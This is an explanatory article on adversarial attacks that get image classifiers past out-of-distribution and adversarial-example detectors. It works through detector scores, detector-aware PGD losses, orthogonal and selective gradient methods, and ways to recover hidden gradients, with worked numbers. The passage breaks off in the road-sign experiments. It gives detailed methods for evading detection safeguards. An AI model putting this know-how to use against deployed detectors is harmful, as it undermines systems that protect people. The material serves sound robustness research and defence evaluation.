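# Adversarial attacks that fool both out-of-distribution detectors and adversarial-example detectors

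## What the two kinds of detector do, and what fooling both means

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as types of road sign. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which have two well-documented weaknesses. They return a class for every picture, including pictures that belong to none of the classes, and an attacker can make them give a wrong answer by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Engineers therefore often guard a classifier with detectors. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much an input differs from the training data, and an adversarial-example detector scores signs of deliberate tampering. Each rejects an input whose score passes a threshold. To defeat a system with both detectors, an attacker has to get an input past them and still control the classifier's answer.

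Research on the two kinds of detector developed separately. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) surveyed the overlap between the two fields in *Out-of-Distribution Data* and found that the vast majority of work dealt with one problem or the other. This separation is one reason why a claim to have fooled "both" can mean several different things.

### Logits, confidence and features

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The lists produced between the input and the last layer are called hidden-layer features. Features near the input tend to reflect edges, colours and textures, while those near the output correspond more closely to the classes. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

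Logits can take any size or sign. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that they read like probabilities. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on, class i receives

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes. The largest of these values is the softmax confidence. Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest lead becomes near-certainty: with two classes, a lead of 5 in the logits gives a confidence of 0.993. High confidence is thus weak evidence that the picture belongs to any class at all. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

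### Four kinds of input

An in-distribution input is of the same kind as the classifier's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source and usually belongs to none of the classes. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ship, cat and truck. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a photograph of a mushroom is OOD. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the alteration, usually by capping how much each pixel value can change on a scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, each value can change by up to 8.

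Earlier research on adversarial examples mostly altered in-distribution images. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered OOD images until the classifier assigned them a class the attacker had chosen. The resulting adversarial OOD input is the last of four kinds of input. The table gives the mean confidences that Sehwag and colleagues reported for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

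| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaltered** | Ordinary input, such as a photograph of a ship. Mean confidence 0.99. The system should classify it. | OOD input, such as a photograph of a mushroom. Mean confidence 0.53. The system should reject it. |
| **Altered** | Adversarial example, such as the ship with small pixel changes. Mean confidence 1.00. The system should still answer "ship", or reject it. | Adversarial OOD input, such as the mushroom with small pixel changes. Mean confidence 1.00. The system should reject it. |

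Confidence separates the ship from the mushroom well enough until the image is altered. The figures also show why an attacker would alter an OOD image. An unaltered one gets a low confidence, which a detector can catch, and the attacker can't choose which class it receives. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a mailbox that a driving system accepts as a stop sign. It also describes the reverse attack, in which small changes to a real stop sign make the OOD detector reject it, so the car never acts on it.

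### How OOD detectors compute a score

The detectors described here are post-hoc, meaning that engineers add them to a trained classifier without retraining it. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which accepts an input only if its softmax confidence exceeds a threshold. They relied on the observation that this confidence tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ordinary ones, without assuming that it was an accurate probability. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) still call this old method widely used and treat it and its main successors as baselines for new detectors.

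One of those successors is the energy score. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, sum up all the logits in a single number:

E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, normally 1, and the logarithm is natural. Large logits give a low (strongly negative) energy, which is typical of ordinary inputs, so the detector rejects inputs whose energy is too high. At T = 1, the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Adding the largest logit cancels information about the overall size of the logits, which Liu and colleagues argue helps to distinguish OOD inputs. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an OOD picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

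Suppose a classifier with the classes "stop", "yield" and "speed limit" receives an image of a mailbox and outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The confidence is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67, and the energy is −log 11.11 = −2.41. A detector that accepts only confidences above 0.90 would reject the mailbox, and so would one that accepts only energies below −4.

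An attacker who wants the answer "speed limit" now alters the pixels until the third logit rises from 0 to 5 while the others stay the same. The exponential of 5 is 148.41, which brings the sum of the exponentials to 158.52. The confidence is now 0.94 and the energy −5.07, so both detectors accept the mailbox, and the answer has changed from "stop" to "speed limit". Raising one logit produced the chosen label and got the image past both detectors, which is why detectors that use only the logits are natural targets.

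The two scores can disagree, though. If the attacker had instead added 3 to each of the original logits, making them 5, 4 and 3, the confidence would have stayed at 0.67 and the energy would have dropped to −5.41. The energy detector would have accepted the mailbox, while the confidence detector would have rejected it.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax confidence but changed the way it is computed. Their detector, ODIN, has two steps. It divides the logits by a large temperature, often 1,000, before applying softmax. At such a temperature the exponentials are almost straight lines, and with N classes the score comes very close to

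(1/N) · (1 + (largest logit − average logit) / T)

so it measures how far the top logit stands above the average of all of them. For the mailbox this lead is 1 before the attack and about 2.33 after it. The scores, 0.33367 and 0.33411, differ only in the fourth decimal place, but the threshold sits on the same fine scale. ODIN's other step nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. Liang and colleagues found that the nudge could raise scores more for in-distribution images than for OOD ones, which widens the gap. The nudge uses the same gradient calculation as an adversarial attack, here in the service of the defence.

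Lee, Lee and colleagues took a different route and looked at the features. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), they compute the average feature list μ_c for each class c in the training data, along with a covariance matrix C that records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. For an input with features h(x), the score is

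M(x) = max over c of −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. The inverse matrix C⁻¹ scales each departure from the average according to the usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A departure of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature, but only 0.25 if it is in the second. An input far from every class average gets a very negative score, and the detector rejects it even if the classifier is highly confident. The full method slightly perturbs the image, as ODIN does, then computes a score at several layers and combines the scores with learned weights. Lee and colleagues also proposed using this score to detect adversarial examples.

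### How adversarial-example detectors compute a score

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) detects adversarial examples by comparing the classifier's predictions on the original image and on a simplified copy. The copy has fewer colour levels, say 32 per channel instead of 256, or has each pixel smoothed towards its neighbours. An ordinary image of a ship still looks like a ship to a person after this, and the classifier usually still labels it as one. In an adversarial example, the simplification often destroys the pattern that fooled the classifier, so the prediction changes sharply.

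The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of softmax probabilities, so it ranges from 0 (identical) to 2 (complete certainty in two different classes). If the probabilities change from 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the score is 0.10. If they change instead to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, it is 1.70. Xu and colleagues apply several simplifications and keep the largest score. Their combined detector rejected CIFAR-10 inputs that scored above about 1.14. The threshold was 0.0029 for handwritten digits, where simplification hardly changes the predictions.

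MagNet, the work of Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, starts from the image itself. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into an internal code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Meng and Chen train it on ordinary images only, so it should rebuild those well and others badly. The score is the reconstruction error, the distance between the image and its rebuilt copy:

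R(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

where ae(x) is the copy. They set the threshold on a held-out set of ordinary images, so that the detector rejects no more than a chosen share of them. Some adversarial examples have small reconstruction errors. For these MagNet adds a check much like feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's probabilities for the image and for the copy. An image that passes every check does not go to the classifier directly. The classifier sees a rebuilt copy, which may already have lost the attacker's changes.

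### Counting the errors

Changing a detector's threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. The miss rate is the share of OOD or adversarial inputs that the detector accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate is 5%, then report the miss rate. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped pictures from another collection as the OOD inputs, Liang and colleagues cut the miss rate from 34.7% with plain softmax confidence to 4.3% with ODIN. On a second network, the miss rate fell less, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

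Published papers rarely use the terms "miss rate" and "false-alarm rate", which avoid confusion over what "false positive" means. Liang and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, count in-distribution inputs as positive, so their "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector accepted. Xu and colleagues and Meng and Chen count attacked inputs as positive, so theirs is an ordinary image that the detector rejected. Sehwag and colleagues call an accepted OOD input a "false negative". A false positive rate of 5% can therefore mean that the detector accepted 5% of OOD inputs or that it rejected 5% of ordinary ones.

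AUROC, another common measure, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks the ordinary input as more suspicious. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC is the same whichever class is called positive. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many bad inputs. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Liu and colleagues, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.91 across six OOD collections, but it missed 51% of the OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The energy score lowered the miss rate to 33% but raised the AUROC only to 0.92.

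None of these measures takes into account which label the classifier assigned. An attacker who wants a mailbox classified as a stop sign gains little if the system accepts the image but labels it a speed limit sign. The joint success rate is the share of attacked inputs that pass the detector and also get a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the label the attacker chose.

### Why the two jobs differ

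Whether an OOD detector should reject a slightly altered photograph of a ship depends on what "distribution" means. Chen and colleagues define it by content, so a change too small to alter what a picture shows doesn't affect whether the picture is in-distribution. The altered ship is therefore still in-distribution, and an OOD detector is correct to accept it even if the classifier then labels it a truck. The error is in the classifier, or in an adversarial-example detector that should have caught the tampering.

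To support the definition, they attacked classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along a gradient and brings the result back within a permitted budget after each one. The budget allowed each pixel value to change by at most 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. They then ran nine OOD detection methods on the resulting images, with thresholds set to reject 5% of ordinary images. The methods rejected between 4% and 13% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, and between 0.06% and 8% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

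These numbers show that OOD detectors make poor adversarial-example detectors, but they are weaker evidence that the altered images are typical of the training data. The detector based on plain softmax confidence rejected only 0.06% of the altered images, while the same threshold rejects 5% of ordinary images. The attack evidently made the classifier more confident about the altered images than it usually is about ordinary ones, so the detector accepted them for a reason that has little to do with how typical they are.

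Other researchers define these categories differently. For Meng and Chen, a normal example is one that occurs naturally for the task, which excludes anything an attacker manufactured. Their definition of an adversarial example even covers a picture with no digit in it that a digit classifier labels anyway, so the job of their detector, MagNet, overlaps with OOD detection. Gursoy and Mansard count adversarially altered ordinary images among the shifts that an OOD detector should catch. A detector that accepts one of these images, such as an altered ship, fails by their standard but succeeds by that of Chen and colleagues. A report that an OOD detector "misses adversarial attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. Adversarial OOD inputs cause less confusion, because an altered mushroom is still a mushroom, and the OOD detector should reject it under every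 definition.

### Three meanings of "fooling both"

In the loosest sense, fooling both means that one attack method succeeded against an OOD detector and an adversarial-example detector in separate tests. Sehwag and colleagues tested ODIN and one other OOD detector in one set of experiments, and feature squeezing and MagNet in another. Such results show that the method is versatile, but not that any single image would have fooled both detectors, because the attacker could tailor each image to the one detector it faced.

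Fooling both can also mean fooling a single detector that uses one score, such as the Mahalanobis score, to detect both OOD inputs and adversarial examples. An input that passes this shared detector faces no other check. However, Karunanayake and colleagues note that some methods of this kind use different weights and thresholds for the two tasks. In practice, these are two separately tuned versions of the same method, and an input that passes one may not pass the other.

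The most demanding claim is that an attack fools stacked detectors, where the system runs an OOD detector and an adversarial-example detector on every input and rejects the input if either score crosses its threshold. The attack succeeds only if the same image passes both detectors and the classifier gives it the attacker's chosen label. Separate pass rates aren't enough to show how often this happens, so the joint success rate has to be measured on the stacked system. If 60% of a set of attacked images pass the first detector and 60% of the same set pass the second, the share that passes both can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If the two figures come from different images, each built for its own detector, the share could be zero.

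### What the attacker knows

Success rates also depend on how much access the attacker has. A full-knowledge, or "white-box", attacker has the classifier's structure and parameters, the training data and every detail of the defences, and can therefore compute exactly how each pixel affects each logit and each detector score. A query-only attacker can submit images and read the output, typically the probability of each class, but must estimate each pixel's effect from repeated trials. Sehwag and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge in most of their experiments, because a defence that works only while its details are secret offers little assurance.

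The meaning of "black-box", the usual opposite of "white-box", also varies between papers. Sehwag and colleagues use it for the query-only attacker, while Meng and Chen use it for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but does not know the parameters of MagNet. Meng and Chen add a "gray-box" attacker, who knows everything about the defence except those parameters, including its structure and training set. To counter that attacker, they propose keeping many different autoencoders and picking one at random for each session or image.

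A detector-aware, or adaptive, attack uses knowledge of the detector to try to evade it. Attacks aimed only at the classifier are a much easier test for a detector, and many detectors were first tested this way. For example, Xu and colleagues reported that feature squeezing caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits and about 85% on CIFAR-10, with around 5% false alarms, but the eleven attacks they used did not take the squeezing into account. They left its robustness against adaptive attackers to further work.

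## How an attack is built against a classifier and its detectors together

An attack on a classifier protected by detectors extends an older attack on the classifier alone. In both, an attacker with full knowledge of the system chooses a loss, a number that shrinks as the attack gets closer to success, and changes the pixels step by step to reduce it. The main difficulty is finding a loss that covers all of the attacker's goals and that small pixel changes can reduce.

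### Attacking the classifier alone

To move an image x into a target class t, the attacker usually minimises the cross-entropy loss

L(x′, t) = −log p_t(x′)

where x′ is the altered image and p_t(x′) is the softmax probability of the target class. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that engineers also use to train networks, produces the whole list in one pass back through the network. PGD then repeats the update

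x_{k+1} = Π[x_k − α · sign(∇L(x_k, t))]

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the step size α in the direction that lowers the loss. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 and rises at every step reaches 108 after four steps. The next step takes it to 110, and the projection brings it back to 108.

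PGD dates from 2017 work by Madry and colleagues, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. Attackers often run the search several times from random starting points within the budget, because a single run can get stuck in a local optimum.

Raising the target's probability also raises the classifier's confidence, so this attack often passes detectors that reject low-confidence inputs, even though it isn't designed to evade them. In the mailbox example, the classifier's answer changes from "stop" to "speed limit" once the "speed limit" logit passes 2. At 2.1 the confidence is 0.45 and the loss is 0.81, so PGD keeps changing the input. At 5, where both detectors accepted the mailbox, the loss has fallen to 0.07. Sehwag and colleagues concluded that causing a confident wrong answer and evading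 a confidence-based OOD detector are the same goal for an attacker.

The argument does not apply to every detector. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so PGD can also reduce it by lowering the other logits. Logits of −3, −4 and 1 give a confidence of 0.98 and a loss of 0.02, which is better for the attacker than the earlier result. But the energy is now −1.02, so a detector that accepts only energies below −4 rejects the mailbox.

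Very high confidence can also reveal an attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that PGD tends to produce examples that the classifier labels with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest possible change tend to produce examples abnormally close to the boundary between two classes. A detector can check for either trait. An attacker who knows this can aim for a typical level of confidence instead.

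### Adding the detectors to the loss

The usual way to handle a detector is to add its score to the loss:

minimise L(x′, t) + λ · D(x′), with every pixel value within ε of the original

Here D is the detector's suspicion score, such as the energy, the squared Mahalanobis distance or MagNet's reconstruction error. The weight λ sets how much evading the detector counts relative to reaching the target class. PGD works as before but follows the gradient ∇L + λ∇D. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) used this loss against six OOD detectors in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*. They ran PGD for 100 to 1,000 steps with ε = 8, varied λ and reported the best results, with both the joint success rate and the miss rate.

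With several detectors, the attacker can add a term for each one, λ₁D₁ + λ₂D₂ and so on. Every term then keeps pulling on the image even after its detector has accepted it. To avoid this, the attacker can penalise only the detectors that still reject:

L(x′, t) + Σⱼ λⱼ · max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

where τⱼ is the threshold of detector j. When a score falls to its threshold, its penalty and the gradient of that penalty become zero. The penalty returns if a later step pushes the score back up. An attacker who wants a safety margin can set τⱼ slightly below the real threshold.

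*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) used a penalty of this kind against a detector by Feinman and colleagues, which rejects an image if its features lie far from those of training images in the predicted class. The attack first fooled the classifier while ignoring the detector, then started the joint search from the result, so that each phase could have its own weight. It evaded the detector on handwritten digits, but the average Euclidean size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice it.

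Against other detectors, Carlini and Wagner treated rejection as one more class. If the classifier's largest logit is Z, and the detector's output d is positive when it rejects, the extra class receives the logit (d + 1) · Z. With Z = 5, a detector output of 0.2 gives the extra class a logit of 6, so the input is rejected, while an output of −0.2 gives it a logit of 4, so the classifier's answer stands. A standard targeted attack on this enlarged classifier must get past the detector to reach its target class. Against one detector network, the method succeeded on every handwritten digit they tried, with an average change of 2.31.

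### When the gradients conflict

A weighted sum works only when the weight λ suits both gradients. For example, in an image with two pixel values, the direction (1, 0) might move the classifier's output toward the target fastest, while (−0.6, 0.8) lowers the detector's score fastest. The gain on either goal from a small step is the dot product of the step and that goal's direction. A step of (1, 0) therefore gains 1 on the classifier but loses 0.6 on the detector.

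A step along the weighted sum is (1 − 0.6λ, 0.8λ), which gains the attack 1 − 0.6λ against the classifier and λ − 0.6 against the detector.

| λ | Gain on the classifier | Gain on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |

Both gains are positive only if λ lies between 0.6 and about 1.67. This range shrinks as the directions become more opposed. If the first entry of the detector's direction were −0.95 instead of −0.6, and the direction still had length 1, λ would have to lie between 0.95 and about 1.05.

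The range also depends on the size of the gradients. If the detector's gradient were ten times as long, at (−6, 8), λ would have to lie between 0.06 and about 0.17. A weight of 1, which worked well before, would now set the attack on the classifier back by 5. Gradients change in both size and direction as the image changes, so a weight that suits the start of an attack may no longer work by the end.

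In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) identify a basic weakness of the weighted sum, which is that in the worst case no single weight λ works throughout the search. They also describe "perturbation waste", in which the attack pushes one score far past its threshold while the other requirement remains unmet. For example, the attack might use up the allowed pixel changes on evading the detector while the classifier still gives the image its original label.

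Their selective method drops λ. Each step follows only the classifier's gradient if the current label is not yet the target, and only the detector's gradient if it is. In the example, a step of (1, 0) followed by one of (−0.6, 0.8) leaves a net gain of 0.4 on each goal, because each step undoes part of the other. If the two directions were almost exactly opposed, the search would mostly go back and forth.

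The orthogonal method removes the conflict from each step. The classifier's direction (1, 0) has a component of −0.6 along the detector's direction, and subtracting that component gives

(1, 0) − (−0.6) · (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

This step gains 0.64 on the classifier. On the detector it gains −0.6 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0, so a small enough step leaves the suspicion score almost unchanged. On the detector's turn, the same subtraction gives (0, 0.8), which gains 0.64 on the detector and nothing on the classifier. The formula Bryniarski and colleagues printed, read in the usual notation, subtracts a different component, but their explanation makes clear that the step should be at right angles to the other goal's gradient. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) repeats the printed formula.

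In an image with only two pixel values, just one line is at right angles to a given direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker facing several detectors could in principle remove a component for each of them and still have thousands of directions left. Only an experiment can show whether any of those directions are useful within the budget.

### Results against four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their methods on four published detectors of adversarial examples:

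- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that gradient attacks tend to find. It rejects images whose features resemble the known effect of those patterns.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to tell ordinary from adversarial inputs by their hidden-layer features.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that sees a transformed version of the image.
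- The steganalysis detector examines differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique for finding messages hidden in images.

For each image, Bryniarski and colleagues picked a random wrong class as the target. The table gives joint success rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, with budgets converted to the 0 to 255 scale. The second column shows the attack success rates from the original evaluations, which Bryniarski and colleagues report for the smaller budget.

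| Detector | Earlier attacks | Orthogonal, ε ≈ 2.6 | Selective, ε ≈ 2.6 | Orthogonal, ε ≈ 8 | Selective, ε ≈ 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 100% | not run |

The steganalysis tests used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the others used CIFAR-10. Stricter thresholds helped only partly. Even with thresholds that rejected half of all ordinary images, too many false alarms for any practical system, the orthogonal method with ε ≈ 8 succeeded on 62% to 98% of images, depending on the detector.

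The designers of the honeypot defence and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the adversarial examples got past their detectors. The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network.

The selective method did much better than the orthogonal one on Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, so neither is always the right choice. The comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding conflict between gradients, because the earlier figures come from the defences' own evaluations and don't include a carefully tuned weighted sum. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their attack blindly to new defences. Each image was tested against only one detector, so the results don't show that any image would fool two.

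### Hidden gradients and how attackers recover them

All of these methods need a gradient that gives a useful direction for changing the image. Many defences process the image in a way that makes the gradient useless without removing the underlying weakness. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) groups the causes into randomness, long chains of computation, and operations that make the gradient missing or incorrect.

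Rounding is the simplest case. When feature squeezing reduces a colour channel to 32 levels, it maps every pixel value from 95 to 102 to the same level. Changing a value from 98 to 99 does not change the rounded value, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But changing a value from 102 to 103 raises the rounded value by about 8, so the classifier is still sensitive to the pixel even though the gradient is zero.

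Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around rounding with a smooth stand-in, a similar function that has a usable gradient. They run the image forward through the real system, including the rounding, and use the stand-in only in the backward pass. The simplest stand-in returns its input unchanged. Each attack step is then slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Against two defences, using the stand-in in both directions was completely ineffective or many times less effective. Sehwag and colleagues used stand-ins to attack feature squeezing, and Bryniarski and colleagues built one for the pixel-difference counts in the steganalysis detector.

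Filters differ in how much of the gradient they hide from an attacker. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, so the gradient reaches only the pixel that supplied that value and is zero for the rest. An averaging filter hides none of the gradient, because every pixel in the neighbourhood contributes smoothly to the result. Carlini and Wagner treated a 3 × 3 averaging filter as one more layer of the network, and their attack then needed no larger changes than it did without the filter. If a filter cleans an image over many rounds and each round halves the gradient, about a millionth of it remains after 20 rounds. Athalye and colleagues handle such cases by searching over different variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through every round.

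Random noise makes the gradient unreliable in a different way. If a defence adds new noise or drops different pixels each time, a gradient computed from one random draw may point in a direction that doesn't help on the next. The attacker therefore computes the gradient for many draws and follows the average:

∇L ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L(x′, rᵢ)

where rᵢ is one draw of the defence's randomness. What the draws have in common remains, while their individual noise tends to cancel. Tramèr and colleagues applied this to ME-Net, a defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. An attack with a stand-in for the reconstruction, but no averaging, left the classifier with 35% accuracy. Averaging 40 gradients at each step cut that to 15%.

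Averaging over a detector's random noise helps an attacker only if the loss being averaged is the right one. Roth and colleagues designed a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits shift more than they would for an ordinary image. It resisted an attack that combined PGD with averaging, because the classifier's confidence in the attacked images was still abnormally high. Tramèr and colleagues moved the attacked image's logits towards those of an ordinary image from another class. This reduced the detection rate to 17% with one source of noise and 10% with ten, and adding averaging reduced it to zero.

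Carlini and Wagner had a similar problem with another detector by Feinman and colleagues, which switches off random parts of the network and rejects an image if its predictions vary too much. They first treated rejection as an extra class, but the detector still caught 60% of their examples. The detector's score came from softmax probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no constant weight suited the whole search. They then dropped the score, sampled several fixed versions of the randomised network, and searched for one image that all of them would give the target label. This also made the predictions consistent, and 98% of attempts succeeded. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as for an unprotected classifier, but they were still too small to see.

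### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

The detector with random switching looked strong until Carlini and Wagner attacked the same defence with a different loss. An attack may fail because the detector is robust, but it may equally fail because of a poor λ, a hidden gradient or too few steps. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful method is enough to break a defence, whereas its designer has to show that no method can succeed.

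Some results suggest that an attack is faulty. Athalye and colleagues advise suspicion if a single large step beats many small ones, if an attacker who can only query the model beats one with full knowledge of it, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. The success rate should also rise with the size of the allowed change and reach 100% when there is no limit, since an attacker who may change every pixel can simply submit a different picture. Sehwag and colleagues found that even unlimited changes left one OOD detector's miss rate well short of 100%, and they suspected uninformative gradients.

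In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they examined, using attacks designed for each one. One detector caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. They recommended that designers test against strong attacks aimed at the detector itself and report false alarms alongside detection rates. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine recent defences relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

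Tramèr and colleagues report that by 2020 almost every new defence had been tested against detector-aware or other adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They still broke or substantially weakened all thirteen defences they examined. Most of the original evaluations had included an adaptive attack, but it was poorly suited to the defence.

A small mistake in an attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested. This defence, by Yin and colleagues, has a separate detector for each class, and only the detector for the predicted class decides whether to accept the image. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand their attacks. Its designers had tested it with an attack that fooled the classifier and then targeted the detectors for all the wrong classes at once,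 which wasted some of the allowed pixel change on detectors that played no part in the decision. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one target class at a time and attacked only its detector. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. They concluded that no single attack would have been enough for all thirteen defences and that researchers have to adapt the attack to each one by hand.

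*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) analyses the gradients of the adaptive loss as well as the detector's performance under attack. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) sets out a fuller standard, in which an evaluation should attack each detector directly, include attacks it was not trained on, check that every image stays within the perturbation budget, and report how often the attack fools the classifier. The paper applies this standard to detectors based on softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and hidden-layer features, attacking each through its own score with ε = 8. Between 97% and 100% of the images that reached their target class also passed the detector.

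They applied the same standard to their own detector, a second network trained on detector-aware attacks, which rejects an image if it gives the classifier's answer too little probability. With ε = 8, between 51% and 57% of successful adversarial examples passed the detector, depending on the dataset. The results were almost identical for three attack procedures, two of which were not used in training. Another attack limited the Euclidean size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, and about 95% of its successful examples passed on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of house numbers. Part of that increase may be because this attack was allowed larger changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, its Euclidean limit was 3.0, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by ε = 8 gives a Euclidean size of about 1.7.

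## Experiments that start from out-of-distribution images

The claim that attacks can fool both kinds of detector comes mainly from two linked studies at Princeton University (Sehwag and colleagues, 2019; Song and colleagues, 2020). In both, the attacker starts from an out-of-distribution (OOD) image, which belongs to none of the classifier's classes, and alters it until the classifier gives it a label of the attacker's choice. The 2019 experiments covered OOD detectors and adversarial-example detectors separately. The 2020 experiments attacked the classifier and an OOD detector together but included no adversarial-example detector.

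### Road signs

The idea of starting from an unrelated image came from work on road signs. *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) studied how an attacker could use the many round objects that a car's camera records but that are not signs. The paper's recognition system finds circles in a video frame, classifies each as one of 43 types of sign, and discards it if the confidence is low. The system labeled one logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59 and rejected it. After small pixel changes, it labeled the logo "stop" with a confidence of 1.0 and accepted it.

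They then printed altered signs as 30-inch posters, fixed them to a pole and drove towards them at about 10 miles per hour with a camera behind the windscreen. The system gave altered logos the target label in 56.6% of the frames in which it detected them. The figure was 95.2% for "custom signs", blank coloured discs to which the attack had added a shape or a phrase such as "Hello, World". Sehwag and colleagues later cited the 95.2% as evidence that OOD attacks work outside the laboratory.

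That number is a share of video frames from only two printed signs. In *DARTS* (2018), the full version of the study, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues say they picked signs that had done well in simulation. The attack could paint only certain areas of the custom signs, but it could change the pixels there by any amount. Selection made a large difference on a second network that the attack had not used. The best custom sign fooled this network in 97.7% of frames, while only 3.3% of all the custom signs fooled it in digital tests.

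Sitawarin and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. In digital tests, it cut the success rate from 54.3% to 2.5% for attacks that started from real road signs. For attacks that started from logos, the rate fell from 85.7% to 11.4%, which was still more than four times the rate for road signs. This was a weak version of the defence because the training used a simple one-step attack. It was still unknown how well feature squeezing and MagNet would work against attacks that start from out-of-distribution images.

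### The 2019 experiments on OOD detectors

Sehwag and colleagues, including both lead authors from the road-sign work, studied that question using 11 networks trained on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each training dataset, they used five sources of OOD images. For CIFAR-10, these were MNIST, ImageNet, the VOC12 photograph collection, 10,000 photographs from the internet, and random noise whose pixel values follow a bell curve around mid-grey.

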